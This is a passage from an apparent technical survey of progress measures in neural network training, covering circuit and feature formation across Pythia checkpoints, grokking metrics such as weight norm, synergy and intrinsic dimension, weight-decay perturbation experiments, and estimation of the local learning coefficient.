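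The 1B model learned later, between 315 and 839 billion tokens, to give no label when every label in the prompt occurs only once. It gave a label on 60% to 73% of such prompts at the first three checkpoints, and on 3% to 17% at the last three. The last ability to appear was finding the right label among labels that each occur once. The 7B model could do this with 67% accuracy by 630 billion tokens, but the 1B model never learned it. Each condition had only thirty prompts, so the order of these steps is more reliable than the exact percentages.

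Circuits for facts may form differently. Kendiukhov describes research on models that learn new facts during further training. In that research, each circuit's connections change rapidly at first and then settle, and later training mostly refines the computation within this stable structure. The rate at which connections enter and leave a circuit could serve as a progress measure, but researchers would first have to subtract the ordinary variation between repeated searches for the circuit.

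### Following features across checkpoints

Learned features, unlike heads, have no fixed position in a model. Sparse autoencoders trained on different checkpoints give unrelated lists of features, and an autoencoder trained on one checkpoint works less well on another. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) addresses this by training a continual series of autoencoders across the checkpoints. Most later studies use a crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for several checkpoints.

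A crosscoder reads the activations *x*₁, *x*₂, … that the checkpoints produce on the same token and computes one shared list of feature activations *f*. It then reconstructs each checkpoint's activations separately:

*x̂*ₜ = *f*₁*v*ₜ,₁ + *f*₂*v*ₜ,₂ + … + *b*ₜ

Here *v*ₜ,ᵢ is the direction of feature *i* at checkpoint *t*. The sparsity penalty grows with both a feature's activation and the length of its direction. If a feature does not exist yet at a checkpoint, the penalty shrinks its direction almost to zero, so the length measures the feature's strength at each checkpoint.

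Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders with up to 98,304 features on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. To check that the length of a feature's direction measures the feature's strength, they trained simple classifiers to detect each feature from a checkpoint's activations. Longer directions tended to have lower classifier error, with an average correlation of −0.87. Most features began to form around step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens, and the directions before and after this point were nearly unrelated. Before step 1,000, the model mainly learned how often single tokens and pairs of tokens occur.

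In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token appeared at around steps 1,000 to 5,000, and most induction features appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Step 10,000 corresponds to about 21 billion tokens, well after the 2.5 to 5 billion tokens at which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form. An induction head can therefore work before all the features associated with it have developed.

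Ge and colleagues ran the two ablations on Pythia-160M, using tasks that tested subject-verb agreement, induction and indirect objects. They ranked features by their estimated effect, averaged over all checkpoints, then removed either the top features or all the others. A few tens of features were enough to disrupt or recover performance throughout training. The metric for induction was the log probability of the correct token, which is the negative of the loss, so the induction result is very close to the pair of curves described at the start of this section.

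The features also showed the mechanism changing. In sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", features for plural nouns appeared before features that recognise the phrase between subject and verb, and three different features were the most important at different times. But all the features come from the middle layer, so the result includes useful features but not the connections that would make them a circuit. The ranking also uses checkpoints from the whole run, including the last.

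In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) compared only two or three checkpoints at a time, chosen where accuracy or activations changed sharply. They used the relative indirect effect to measure when a feature matters for a task. For each checkpoint, they estimated how much switching the feature off would hurt the model's ability to give the right answer, then divided that estimate by the total across the compared checkpoints. Effects of 2, 1 and 1 would give relative effects of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25.

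In Pythia 1B, accuracy on subject-verb agreement rose from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens. The importance score of a feature for the word fragment "-ans" fell from 0.53 at 1 billion tokens to 0.33 at 4 billion and 0.15 at 286 billion. Over the same checkpoints, the score of a feature for nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions", rose from 0 to 0.18 and then 0.82. New grammatical features therefore kept gaining importance long after accuracy had levelled off. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, features shared between languages gradually replaced features for single languages, though Arabic and Hindi shared fewer.

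Because the score is relative, a feature with tiny effects can still score 1 at one checkpoint. Bayazit and colleagues avoid most of this problem by selecting the features with the largest effects first. Training a crosscoder on three checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model took them about 12 hours on one A100 GPU, and they expect difficulties beyond 7 billion parameters. Memory and computation grow in proportion to the number of checkpoints, so a fine-grained curve needs a lot of both. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) applies crosscoders to a model's output weights instead of its activations. It uses 32 checkpoints for each Pythia model, fixed before training any dictionary to avoid picking the checkpoints where something interesting has already shown up.

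### What still depends on the finished model

As Barez and colleagues note, most progress measures are derived from the finished mechanism, as restricted and excluded loss were. This can misrepresent how an ability developed. If some heads performed the task early in training and others later replaced them, a curve for the final heads rises when the replacement happens, long after the model acquired the ability. Searching for the circuit again at every checkpoint avoids this, but Tigges and colleagues warn that circuits found while the model still performs poorly are generally not meaningful. Neither approach works well just before an ability appears, when a progress measure would be most useful.

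Every behaviour also needs its own prompts, metric and circuit. In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) relax this requirement by measuring how much of a layer the model needs for its token predictions in general. For seven models, at eight checkpoints and six layers, they split the activations into components with standard methods, then learned a mask that keeps as few components as possible while preserving the predictions.

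The typical mask kept 6.6% of the available components and lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. A mask trained to reproduce the activations kept 73%. The smaller mask left about 96% of the variation in the activations unexplained, so most of that variation hardly affects the predictions. The method doesn't need a named behaviour, so it also can't show which ability is forming. It fits a new mask at each checkpoint, so masks of similar size may use different components.

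All of this work requires checkpoints, and most deployed models have no public ones. The Pythia models are unusually well suited to it. *Pythia* (2023) explains that they all saw the same data in the same order, and that researchers can link each checkpoint to the exact text the model had trained on by then. Even open models can lack checkpoints from the period when a circuit forms. The first public checkpoint of OLMoE comes after 20 billion tokens, and Xu found its induction circuit already in place there. For the largest commercial models, only the developers can make these measurements.

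## Progress measures computed from activations and weights

Some progress measures can be computed without locating a circuit or knowing the algorithm. They summarise the network's weights, or its activations on a set of inputs, as one number per checkpoint. Most tests of these measures use grokking, because the network fits the training data long before it generalises, so there is time in which a measure can change before test accuracy does.

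### The size of the weights

The simplest measure is the weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. It needs no data and almost no computation. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) argued in *Omnigrok* that the weight norm explains why generalisation comes late.

They held the norm at a series of fixed values, by rescaling the weights after every training step, and recorded how well the network could do at each value. Plotted against the norm, the training loss looks like an L: it is high for very small norms and close to zero for all larger ones. The test loss looks like a U, with its lowest point near some norm *w*c. A network that starts with a much larger norm *w*₀ fits its training examples quickly, in a region where it does badly on new ones. The training loss there is almost flat, so weight decay is the main force still moving the weights. It shrinks the norm exponentially,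 and the norm reaches *w*c after a time

*t* ≈ ln(*w*₀/*w*c) / γ,

where γ is the strength of the weight decay and the unit of time absorbs the learning rate. A network that starts at twice *w*c waits about 0.69/γ, and halving the weight decay doubles the wait. For addition modulo 113, this inverse relation held over roughly two orders of magnitude. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, it held only for γ between about 0.1 and 1. With weaker decay the networks generalised sooner than the formula predicts.

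In the addition network of Nanda and colleagues, the weight norm rises during memorisation and then drops below its starting value as the network generalises. When Liu and colleagues instead held the norm at 0.8 times the standard starting value throughout training, training and test accuracy rose together and the delay in generalisation almost disappeared. They also produced delayed generalisation in networks for digits, film reviews and molecules, where this does not normally happen, by starting with oversized weights and using few training examples. The effect was less dramatic than on arithmetic.

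Later experiments produced grokking without a falling weight norm. *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks* (Golechha, 2024) describes a digit classifier trained with an added loss term that rewards large weights. The classifier still generalised late, while its norm kept rising. *Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Tanishq Kumar and colleagues, who trained networks on modular addition without weight decay and saw the norm increase during the transition.

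The norm can also change while the network's behaviour stays the same. In a ReLU network, doubling a neuron's incoming weight and halving its outgoing one leaves every output the same. If both weights were 1, the sum of their squares rises from 2 to 4.25. So although the norm can control the length of the delay in some set-ups, a curve of the norm is poor evidence about what a network has learned.

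### Sparsity, weight entropy and robustness

Golechha proposed three replacements for the norm:

- **Activation sparsity** is the share of a layer's activations that fall below a small threshold, averaged over the training examples.
- **Absolute weight entropy** is −Σ|*w*| log|*w*|, summed over a layer's weights. It is meant to fall when a few weights come to dominate.
- **Approximate local circuit complexity** is the KL divergence between the network's predictions before and after setting a random 10% of a layer's weights to zero. A low value means that the predictions survive the damage.

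These measures can all be computed without test data, and weight entropy without any data. On MNIST, with 1,000 training images, sparsity levelled off just before test accuracy rose. Weight entropy stayed flat during overfitting and dropped sharply as the network generalised, so it marked the transition but did not predict it. Golechha also reports limited results for a network that classifies film reviews.

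The definition of weight entropy is flawed because it makes the measure depend on the scale of the weights. A true entropy applies to probabilities that add up to 1, so rescaling all the weights would not affect it. A hundred weights of 0.1 have a weight entropy of 23.0, and halving them all to 0.05 lowers it to 15.0, although they are no more concentrated than before. Weights above about 0.37 instead lower the total when they grow. A drop in the measure can therefore come from a change in the overall size of the weights, which is what Golechha wanted to avoid.

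In other experiments, these curves move in different directions. In *Controlling Grokking with Nonlinearity and Data Symmetry* (2024), a similar weight entropy fell during memorisation on arithmetic modulo 53, rose as test accuracy began to improve, and fell again only after test accuracy had peaked. *Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025) reports that the share of inactive neurons drops during memorisation and then climbs, whereas Golechha saw a plateau. Both this turn and generalisation came earlier with stronger weight decay. It is therefore unclear which pattern to expect on a new task. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) uses all three of Golechha's measures for comparison and switches weight decay off, which removes one cause of changes in scale.

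### Information that neurons carry together

Averages over single weights or neurons cannot show whether neurons work in combination. Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, measured this with the O-information, which Rosas and colleagues introduced in *Quantifying High-order Interdependencies via Multivariate Extensions of the Mutual Information* (2019). For *n* variables *X*₁ to *X*ₙ, it is

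Ω = (*n* − 2) *H*(all) + Σⱼ [*H*(*X*ⱼ) − *H*(all except *X*ⱼ)].

*H* is entropy, the amount of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, and two independent fair coins have 2. Ω is positive when redundancy dominates, meaning that several variables carry the same information, and negative when synergy dominates, meaning that information appears only when several variables are viewed together. Two small systems show how this works, and *Characterising directed and undirected metrics of high-order interdependence* (2024) also uses them as reference cases.

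- **Two fair bits and their XOR.** The XOR is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Each of the three variables has 1 bit of entropy. Any two have 2 bits and determine the third, so all three together also have 2. This gives Ω = 1 × 2 + 3 × (1 − 2) = −1.
- **Three copies of one bit.** One variable, two variables and all three have the same entropy, 1 bit. This gives Ω = 1 × 1 + 3 × (1 − 1) = +1.

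A score of 0 does not imply that the variables are independent. Three independent bits score 0, but so do the six variables we get by putting the XOR system and the three copies side by side, because their scores of −1 and +1 cancel. *Heterophily as a generative mechanism for self-organized synergistic interdependencies* (2026) warns about such cancellation.

Clauw and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 250 neurons on addition modulo 97, using 40% of the data and five random seeds. They wanted to find the most synergistic and most redundant sets of neurons at each point in training, but 250 neurons have about 10⁷⁵ subsets. So they grouped neurons with similar activations into 10 clusters and searched all 1,013 combinations of two or more clusters. They used the lowest Ω as the synergy score and the highest as the redundancy score. Calculating these scores requires inputs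 but no labels.

With weak weight decay, synergy rose, fell, rose again, and then declined as test accuracy improved. With stronger weight decay, synergy had a single, larger rise before the decline. Clauw and colleagues interpret the rise as neurons combining into a subnetwork that generalises, and the decline as the removal of connections that the subnetwork does not need. They give the order of these phases but no lead time in epochs. They also suggest that an early peak in synergy could predict grokking, but say that this needs to be checked with more models and statistical tests.

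To test for a causal link, they trained only the synergistic neurons, setting the others to zero. With strong weight decay, this subnetwork generalised in fewer epochs than the whole network. But the other neurons did not do much worse when trained alone, so the experiment provides little evidence that synergy caused the faster generalisation.

The estimates are also rough because clustering may group neurons that do different jobs, as Clauw and colleagues acknowledge. Their entropy calculation adds further error. To make it easy, they transform each variable to follow a bell curve and use a formula that depends only on correlations between pairs. The XOR system has no such correlations, so the formula would score it 0 and miss its synergy. The formula can still detect simpler kinds of synergy, such as that between two independent quantities and their approximate sum.

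### The dimension of the activations

*Less is More* (2025) tracks the intrinsic dimension of a layer's activations during training. A crumpled sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of 2, even though it occupies three-dimensional space, because a point on it can move in only two independent directions. Similarly, a layer's activation vectors may have hundreds of entries and still lie close to a surface of much lower dimension.

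The estimate uses the ratio of a point's distance to its second-nearest neighbour to its distance to its nearest. If the points are spread evenly in *d* dimensions, this ratio exceeds 2 with probability 1/2*ᵈ*, which is 1/2 on a line, 1/4 on a sheet and 1/1,024 in ten dimensions. The method can therefore estimate *d* from the distribution of the ratios. Because the dimension varies from region to region, the method estimates it separately in the neighbourhood of each sampled activation vector and averages the results.

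The main test trained small transformers on addition modulo 197, using between 10% and 50% of the pairs. The dimension was computed only on the training pairs, and it rose over the first few thousand steps in every case. It then fell in the networks that went on to generalise, and stayed mostly flat in those trained on 10% or 15% of the pairs, which did not generalise in the time shown. Training accuracy was almost perfect in all of the networks, so it did not distinguish the two groups. The measure can therefore replace a test set here, but it gives no advance notice of generalisation, because the fall began when test accuracy began to rise.

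*Less is More* also applies the measure to language models during fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task). In a system that tracks what a user wants during a dialogue, loss on held-out data reached its minimum after 7,500 batches, which would normally be a reason to stop training. But accuracy kept improving, and the dimension kept falling, until about 25,000 batches. In an emotion classifier, the average dimension dropped from 9.94 to about 7.25 in one pass through the data, then climbed to about 8 while held-out loss rose. During this rise, the classifier was getting better at rare emotions and worse at common ones, so it was not plain overfitting.

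The absolute numbers depend on the sample size and neighbourhood size, so only changes within one model are meaningful. The calculation took 48 CPU-core-hours for each arithmetic run, mainly because it was repeated so often.

### Separating the encoder from the readout

All these measures give one curve for the whole network. Chou and colleagues instead split the network into an encoder and a readout. The encoder is everything before the last layer and turns an input *x* into a vector φ(*x*), its representation. The readout is the final matrix *W*, which turns that vector into one score per answer, so the network computes *W*φ(*x*). A network could fail on new inputs because its representations are poor or because its readout uses good representations badly, and test accuracy is low in both cases.

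They compute four kinds of measure at each checkpoint:

1. **Critical dimension.** Group the representations by their correct answer and project them onto a few random directions. The critical dimension is roughly the smallest number of directions at which a flat boundary can still separate two groups at least half the time. A low value means that the groups are far from tangled, so even a poorly chosen readout could tell them apart.
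2. **Shape of the groups.** Four numbers describe how wide each group is, how many dimensions it spreads over, and how closely the centres and the directions of spread of different groups line up.
3. **Linear probe.** Freeze the encoder, fit a fresh readout to the training examples and compare its accuracy with the network's own. If the fresh readout does better, the network's readout is at fault.
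4. **Label alignment.** Check whether inputs with the same answer have similar representations. Under simplifying assumptions, this score is proportional to how fast a fresh readout would start to learn.

Alignment can fall even when accuracy does not. Suppose two representations from class A are both at (1, 0) and two from class B are both at (−1, 0). The dot product of two representations is 1 within a class and −1 between classes, which matches the labels exactly, so the alignment is 1. If the class A points move to (1, 3) and (1, −3) and the class B points move to (−1, 3) and (−1, −3), the first entry still separates the classes perfectly. But the second entry, which is unrelated to the class, now dominates the dot products, and the alignment falls to 0.11.

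Chou and colleagues tested the measures on addition modulo 113, on combining reorderings of five objects, and on sparse parity with 3 relevant bits out of 40. They trained a transformer and a simpler MLP on each task. The critical dimension fell from early in training. About 20% to 80% of its total fall on training data, and 5% to 50% on test data, came before test accuracy rose. This conflicts with a strict version of a theory by Tanishq Kumar and colleagues, in which a grokking network first works with nearly fixed features and only later starts to learn new ones. Under that version, the critical dimension should stay constant until test accuracy starts to rise.

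Meanwhile, the readout was learning in a direction that suited the training examples. After training accuracy became perfect but before generalisation began, label alignment was much higher on training data than on test data. This gap then shrank towards zero. Comparison networks that learned the same tasks without a delay had a far smaller gap. Chou and colleagues conclude that in grokking, the encoder improves slowly and steadily while the readout fits the training data faster.

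The shape measures also differed by architecture. As MLPs learned, the centres of their groups became more aligned and the directions of spread less so, while transformers did the opposite. This difference could help to recognise when two networks solve a task differently. Its meaning is less clear, because *Two Speeds of Learning* contradicts itself on whether aligned directions of spread make groups easier or harder to separate.

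Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, measured how long a network's hidden activations can support accurate predictions before the network makes them itself. They trained 20 networks with one hidden layer on addition modulo 31. At regular points they fitted a new readout to the hidden activations, using only the training pairs, and tested it on the remaining pairs. They never put this readout into the network. In every run it reached 90% accuracy more than 3,000 updates before the network did. Over a window of 7,500 updates, the training loss varied by less than 8% while the network's own accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to above 90%. They used an unusual training rule that takes steps of fixed length however small the gradient is, so the lead may differ under ordinary training.

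The split between encoder and readout requires labels but no knowledge of the algorithm. Three of Chou and colleagues' four measures group or compare representations by the right answer, and the probe has to be trained and scored on that answer. The labels are obvious in arithmetic, but in a language model the natural label is the next token. That would group "the cat sat on the" with every other text that continues with "mat", even if the texts require different abilities. To track a particular ability, someone would again have to choose it and collect examples. The calculations are manageable for small networks, where the geometry takes about a minute per checkpoint.

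### A case of grokking that came from the set-up

Chou and colleagues also re-examined the MNIST example from *Omnigrok*, in which a network trains on 1,000 images from oversized starting weights. Before test accuracy rose, the probe's accuracy fell and the critical dimension increased, which means training was making the representations worse. The network's own readout also overfitted much more than the fresh one. The network's final test accuracy was only around 80%. A support vector machine, a much older kind of classifier, can reach about 98% on MNIST, but the comparison is fair only if both learn from the same 1,000 images.

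With ordinary starting weights and 10,000 images, the delay and both warning signs vanished. Chou and colleagues conclude that the late rise was an artefact of the training recipe and reflected a damaged network partly recovering. The delay's disappearance only weakly supports this, because Liu and colleagues' account also predicts that smaller weights and more data would remove the delay. The falling probe accuracy is better evidence, because the representations improved throughout training on the arithmetic tasks.

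This weakens the case for Golechha's measures, because the main experiment used nearly the same setup, with 1,000 images and starting weights eight times the usual size. The curves may therefore reflect recovery from a bad initialization rather than the hidden growth of an ability.

A similar check explained a case of double descent, in which the test accuracy of an image classifier trained on partly wrong labels rises, falls and rises again. A newly trained readout outperformed the network's own on correctly labelled images, so the encoder held information that the network did not use. During the second rise, the representations also came to match the wrong labels better than the right ones.

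### How early the measures move

Most of the results so far show a measure changing along with test accuracy, with only a few clear leads.

| Measure | Data needed | Timing relative to test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Weight norm | None | Falls thousands of epochs earlier on addition modulo 113; rises in other cases |
| Activation sparsity | Training inputs | Levels off just before, on MNIST |
| Weight entropy | None | Drops at the same time on MNIST; rises at that point on arithmetic modulo 53 |
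| Synergy | Inputs | Rises before; no lead time given |
| Local intrinsic dimension | Training inputs | Starts to fall at the same time |
| Critical dimension | Labelled inputs | Falls gradually from early in training |
| Refitted readout | Labelled training and test data | Reaches 90% over 3,000 updates earlier on addition modulo 31 |

The clearest leads come from modular addition, where researchers already knew that the solution builds up slowly. A gradual fall like that of the critical dimension is also hard to use during training, because it shows that the representations are improving but not how much more they need to improve.

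### Parity matching, where earlier measures fail

Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, found a task on which even well-informed measures gave almost no advance warning of grokking. In this task, parity matching, the network receives two numbers from 0 to 47 and must classify them as having the same parity or not. The network has four hidden layers and trains on 304 examples. In the runs they studied, test accuracy stayed near chance for at least 5,000 epochs after the network had fitted those examples.

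The right answers form a checkerboard on the 48 × 48 table of possible inputs, so Lin and Wang could adapt restricted loss, which Nanda and colleagues had built for addition. They kept only the average of the network's outputs and the part that follows the checkerboard, then computed the test loss. In four runs, restricted loss began to fall only about 50 epochs before the ordinary test loss. Because the filter removes the noise from memorised answers, a slowly growing rule should have lowered restricted loss much earlier. Excluded loss did no better and began to rise only around the transition.

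They also adapted two measures from Barak and colleagues' work on sparse parity. The distance of the weights from their starting values levelled off early in training. The share of activity in the last hidden layer that follows the checkerboard stayed near zero until the transition. The weight norm was also uninformative. It stayed within about 4% of its value at the time of fitting and began a steady decline only when the test loss did.

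Something useful may still have been forming inside the network. The reported activity measure tests for the finished checkerboard in the last hidden layer, but a network might first learn whether each number is even, which would appear as stripes in earlier layers. The runs were also unusual. Of 1,000 networks, 177 learned the task and 105 had a long enough plateau followed by a sharp rise. Lin and Wang used the first 30 of these 105 for their main analysis. The result therefore shows that established measures can miss a transition, but not how often they do.

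### Brief changes of weight decay

Lin and Wang's alternative is to disturb training for a moment and see whether generalisation comes sooner or later.

1. Train a network normally and save its complete state every 25 epochs along the plateau, including the optimiser's memory and the state of the random-number generator.
2. From each saved state, start ten copies. In each copy, raise or lower the weight decay by 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 or 0.25 for 500 epochs, then restore it. The normal value in parity matching is 5.0, so the largest change is 5%.
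3. Train every copy until it generalises or reaches epoch 40,000.
4. Record the shift Δ*T*, the epoch at which the copy first reaches a chosen test accuracy minus the epoch at which the undisturbed network does. A negative shift means that the copy generalised earlier.

Early in the plateau, the shifts in when the network generalises follow no pattern. A slightly larger pulse might speed generalisation up where a smaller one slowed it down. Later, the network generalises earlier the more weight decay Lin and Wang add, and later the more they remove. In one run that fitted its training data at epoch 375, this pattern appeared between epochs 5,000 and 5,500. Test accuracy was still at chance then and took roughly another 4,000 epochs to reach 90%.

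To summarise many runs, they fitted a straight line to the five shifts in each direction and computed *R*², the share of the shifts' variation that the line explains. Five values in random order give an *R*² of ¼ on average, so they rescaled it to (*R*² − ¼)/(1 − ¼). An *R*² of 0.85 becomes 0.8, and an *R*² of ¼ becomes 0. Averaged over 30 runs, the rescaled score rose during the plateau and was close to 1 near the plateau's end. Changes in the score were almost uncorrelated with changes in the weight norm (correlation −0.03).

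In a second test, Lin and Wang checked whether the disturbed copies end up at the same solution as the original. They took both networks when they reached 95% test accuracy, blended their weights in 51 proportions, and looked for a rise in test loss between the two. The rise was often large after early pulses, which suggests that the copy had found a different solution. It was close to zero after late pulses, although the ordered shifts in timing remained. They interpret this to mean that training settles on one region of solutions well before the network generalises, and that weight decay mainly sets the pace from then on.

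The order also appeared before test accuracy rose on sparse parity and on addition modulo 67. The addition runs are reassuring because Lin and Wang used all 16, whereas they selected 24 of 508 sparse parity runs. The two findings did not always occur together, however. On addition, the bumps were already small well before the shifts became ordered. When another penalty on large weights replaced weight decay, a clear order emerged only shortly before generalisation.

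The order cannbe determined from the network at epoch 5,000 alone. Finding it requires training the copies until they generalise, with a labelled test set to detect when they do, and by then the outcome is known. For a progress measure, this is a more basic problem than the compute required, which was 239,260 branched training runs from 70 original networks, or about 3,400 for each. The experiment is best understood as evidence that something measurable changes during the plateau, even where the usual curves are flat. Disturbing the weights at a single checkpoint and measuring how the loss responds would take far less compute, and this is the idea behind the local learning coefficient.

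## Progress measures computed from the shape of the loss

The loss assigns a number to every setting of a network's weights, so we can picture it as a landscape in which training moves the network downhill. Around the network's current weights, the loss rises steeply in some directions, gently in others, and not at all in many. The local learning coefficient summarizes this shape as one number per checkpoint. Computing it requires the weights and some training data, but no knowledge of which algorithm, circuit or ability is forming.

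The coefficient comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models in which many weight settings compute the same function. Neural networks are such models, since rescaling a ReLU neuron's weights can change the weight norm without changing the network's behaviour. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) prove in *The Local Learning Coefficient* that such rescaling does not change the coefficient. Their estimates also stayed the same when they rescaled two layers of a small network by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude, although they had to adjust the sampling by hand for each factor.

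### Counting directions by volume

Take a minimum of the loss and collect all the nearby weight settings whose loss is within a tolerance ε of it. Let *V*(ε) be the volume of this set. As the tolerance shrinks towards zero, the volume shrinks as a power of it:

*V*(ε) ≈ *c* · ε^λ

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. In some cases the formula also contains a power of log(1/ε), which matters less. Halving a small error tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ, so λ is also the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights to within the new tolerance.

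| Loss | Settings within ε | λ | Half the number of parameters | Half the Hessian's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *u*² | Interval of length 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| *u*⁴ | Interval of length 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| (*u* + *v*)² | Strip of width proportional to ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

With *u*², tightening the tolerance by a factor of 100, from 0.01 to 0.0001, shortens the interval from 0.2 to 0.02, a factor of 10, or 100^(1/2). With *u*⁴, the same change shortens the interval only from 0.63 to 0.2, a factor of 100^(1/4). With (*u* + *v*)², raising *u* and lowering *v* by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, so the permitted settings form a strip along the line *u* = −*v*. Only the width of the strip depends on the tolerance, so the two parameters count as one.

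In classical statistics, the loss is bowl-shaped around its minimum and λ is half the number of parameters. Counting parameters gives the wrong λ for the loss (*u* + *v*)² because the data determine only the sum. The rank of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, handles this case because it counts the independent directions in which the loss curves. But the loss *u*⁴ has no curvature at zero, so the rank treats *u* as free even though the data constrain it.

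The rank can also mislead when researchers study one part of a network and freeze the rest (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026, *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*). The loss (*y* + *x*²)² has λ = 1/2, which agrees with its rank. If *y* is frozen at zero, the loss becomes *x*⁴, which has λ = 1/4 and rank zero.

λ measures how fast the region of low loss shrinks as the tolerance is lowered, not how wide the region is. For example, 100*u*² and *u*² have the same λ. The interval where 100*u*² stays below a given tolerance is ten times shorter than the interval for *u*², but both shrink at the same rate.

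A low coefficient does not guarantee a simple rule either. Lau and colleagues construct a model with one parameter *w* that computes *w*⁸ times the identity function plus (1 − *w*⁸) times a random lookup table. The model computes the lookup table at *w* = 0, where the coefficient is 1/16, and the identity function at *w* = 1, where the coefficient is 1/2. The coefficient measures how precisely this particular model's weights must be set, and the lookup table needs less precision. Lau and colleagues suspect that real networks are better behaved, but no one has proved it.

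### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can measure a volume in millions of dimensions directly, and exact formulas exist for only a few families of models. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that always finishes, but only for losses that are polynomials in two parameters. For neural networks, Lau and colleagues sample weights near the checkpoint and measure how much the loss rises:

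1. Start from the checkpoint's weights, *w*\*.
2. Take a small step that combines a move down the gradient of the loss on a random batch of data, a pull back towards *w*\*, and random noise.
3. Record the loss on the batch, and repeat step 2 hundreds or thousands of times.
4. Discard the early part of this chain, where the loss is still climbing away from its starting value.
5. Average the remaining losses, subtract the loss at *w*\*, and multiply by *n*β, where *n* is the number of training examples and β is a setting called the inverse temperature.

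Researchers usually run several chains and average the results. The stepping rule is called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. In the ideal case, it visits each weight setting *w* with probability proportional to

exp(−*n*β*L*(*w*) − (γ/2)‖*w* − *w*\*‖²),

where *L* is the loss and γ is the strength of the pull.

Multiplying the average rise in loss by *n*β gives the exponent. If we ignore the pull, the sampled weights have an average loss of 1/(2*n*β) when the loss is *u*², so the exponent is 1/2. When the loss is *u*⁴, the average is 1/(4*n*β) and the exponent is 1/4.

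Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks, which have many layers but no non-linear functions, because a theorem from 2024 gives their coefficients exactly. The estimates were accurate for networks with up to 100 million parameters, at minima known in advance and at minima found by training. Strictly, the theorem gives the lowest coefficient among all the best minima, while Lau and colleagues measured the coefficient at a random one, but they expect little difference.

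Estimates of the coefficient for ordinary networks are much smaller than their parameter counts. A digit classifier with 1.9 million weights had a coefficient of about 1,000. In a larger image classifier, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each led to a lower coefficient and better test accuracy. The training loss fell to zero in most of these runs, so the coefficient distinguished networks that had the same training loss.

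### Choosing the sampler's settings

| Setting | What it controls | Sign that it is too low | Sign that it is too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse temperature β | How strongly the loss restrains the noise | Gently curved directions hardly count | Chains need smaller steps and take longer to settle |
| Localisation γ | The pull back to the checkpoint | The chain escapes to a better solution and the estimate falls, sometimes below zero | The pull drowns out the loss, and the estimate stops reflecting the local shape |
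| Step size | The size of each move and of its noise | The loss is still rising when the chain ends, so the estimate is too low | The estimate explodes |
| Number of steps | How far the chain can explore | The same rising loss and low estimate | Only wasted computation |

The basic check is to plot the loss along each chain. The curve should flatten completely, because even a slow rise can mean the estimate is much too low. Lau and colleagues also calculate how often a stricter sampler would accept each step, and they recommend a step size that gives a rate between 90% and 95%. A lower rate is a sign of numerical errors.

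The theoretically suggested value of β is 1/log *n*. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, found this impractical for large data sets because the steps must be so small that the chain barely explores. They replaced *n* with the batch size of 100, which makes *n*β about 21.7, and set γ to 100 for their main language model.

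These choices affect what the estimate measures. Ji and colleagues show that when the loss is exactly quadratic, a direction with curvature μ contributes

½ · *n*βμ / (*n*βμ + γ).

With Hoogland and colleagues' settings, a direction with a curvature of 100 contributes 0.48 to the practical estimate and a direction with a curvature of 1 contributes 0.09, whereas both contribute 1/2 to the true coefficient. The estimate therefore depends on both the number of directions and their steepness. It depends on the number alone only when *n*β is very large compared with γ.

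### Stages in a small language model

Bayesian statistics gives a reason to expect learning in stages. Given *n* examples, Bayesian inference favours the region of weights with the lowest value of roughly *nL* + λ log *n*. Suppose a simple solution has a loss *L* of 0.5 and a coefficient λ of 10, and a complex one has a loss of 0.4 and a coefficient of 40. The simple solution has the lower value with 1,000 examples (569 against 676), but the complex one has the lower value with 10,000 (4,368 against 5,092). The switch happens at about 2,300 examples. Hoogland and colleagues use this result only as an analogy, because gradient descent is not Bayesian inference.

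They trained a transformer with two layers of eight attention heads each, no MLP layers and about 3 million parameters on ordinary text. They estimated the coefficient throughout training, smoothed the curve, and divided training where the curve levelled off.

| Stage | Training steps | Changes they found |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0 to 900 | The model learns bigrams, meaning which token tends to follow which |
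| LM2 | 900 to 6,500 | It learns common sequences of three and four tokens and starts using positions |
| LM3 | 6,500 to 8,500 | Previous-token heads begin to form |
| LM4 | 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads form, and predictions improve later in the text |
| LM5 | 17,000 to 50,000 | No significant change |

Some of the stage boundaries closely match changes in the model's behavior. The model's predictions were most similar to plain bigram frequencies around step 900, at the end of LM1. Deleting token position information barely affected the model before that boundary but hurt its performance afterward. The boundaries are not clearly visible in the loss. Five training runs with different random seeds all had the first four stages, though the last stage sometimes split further.

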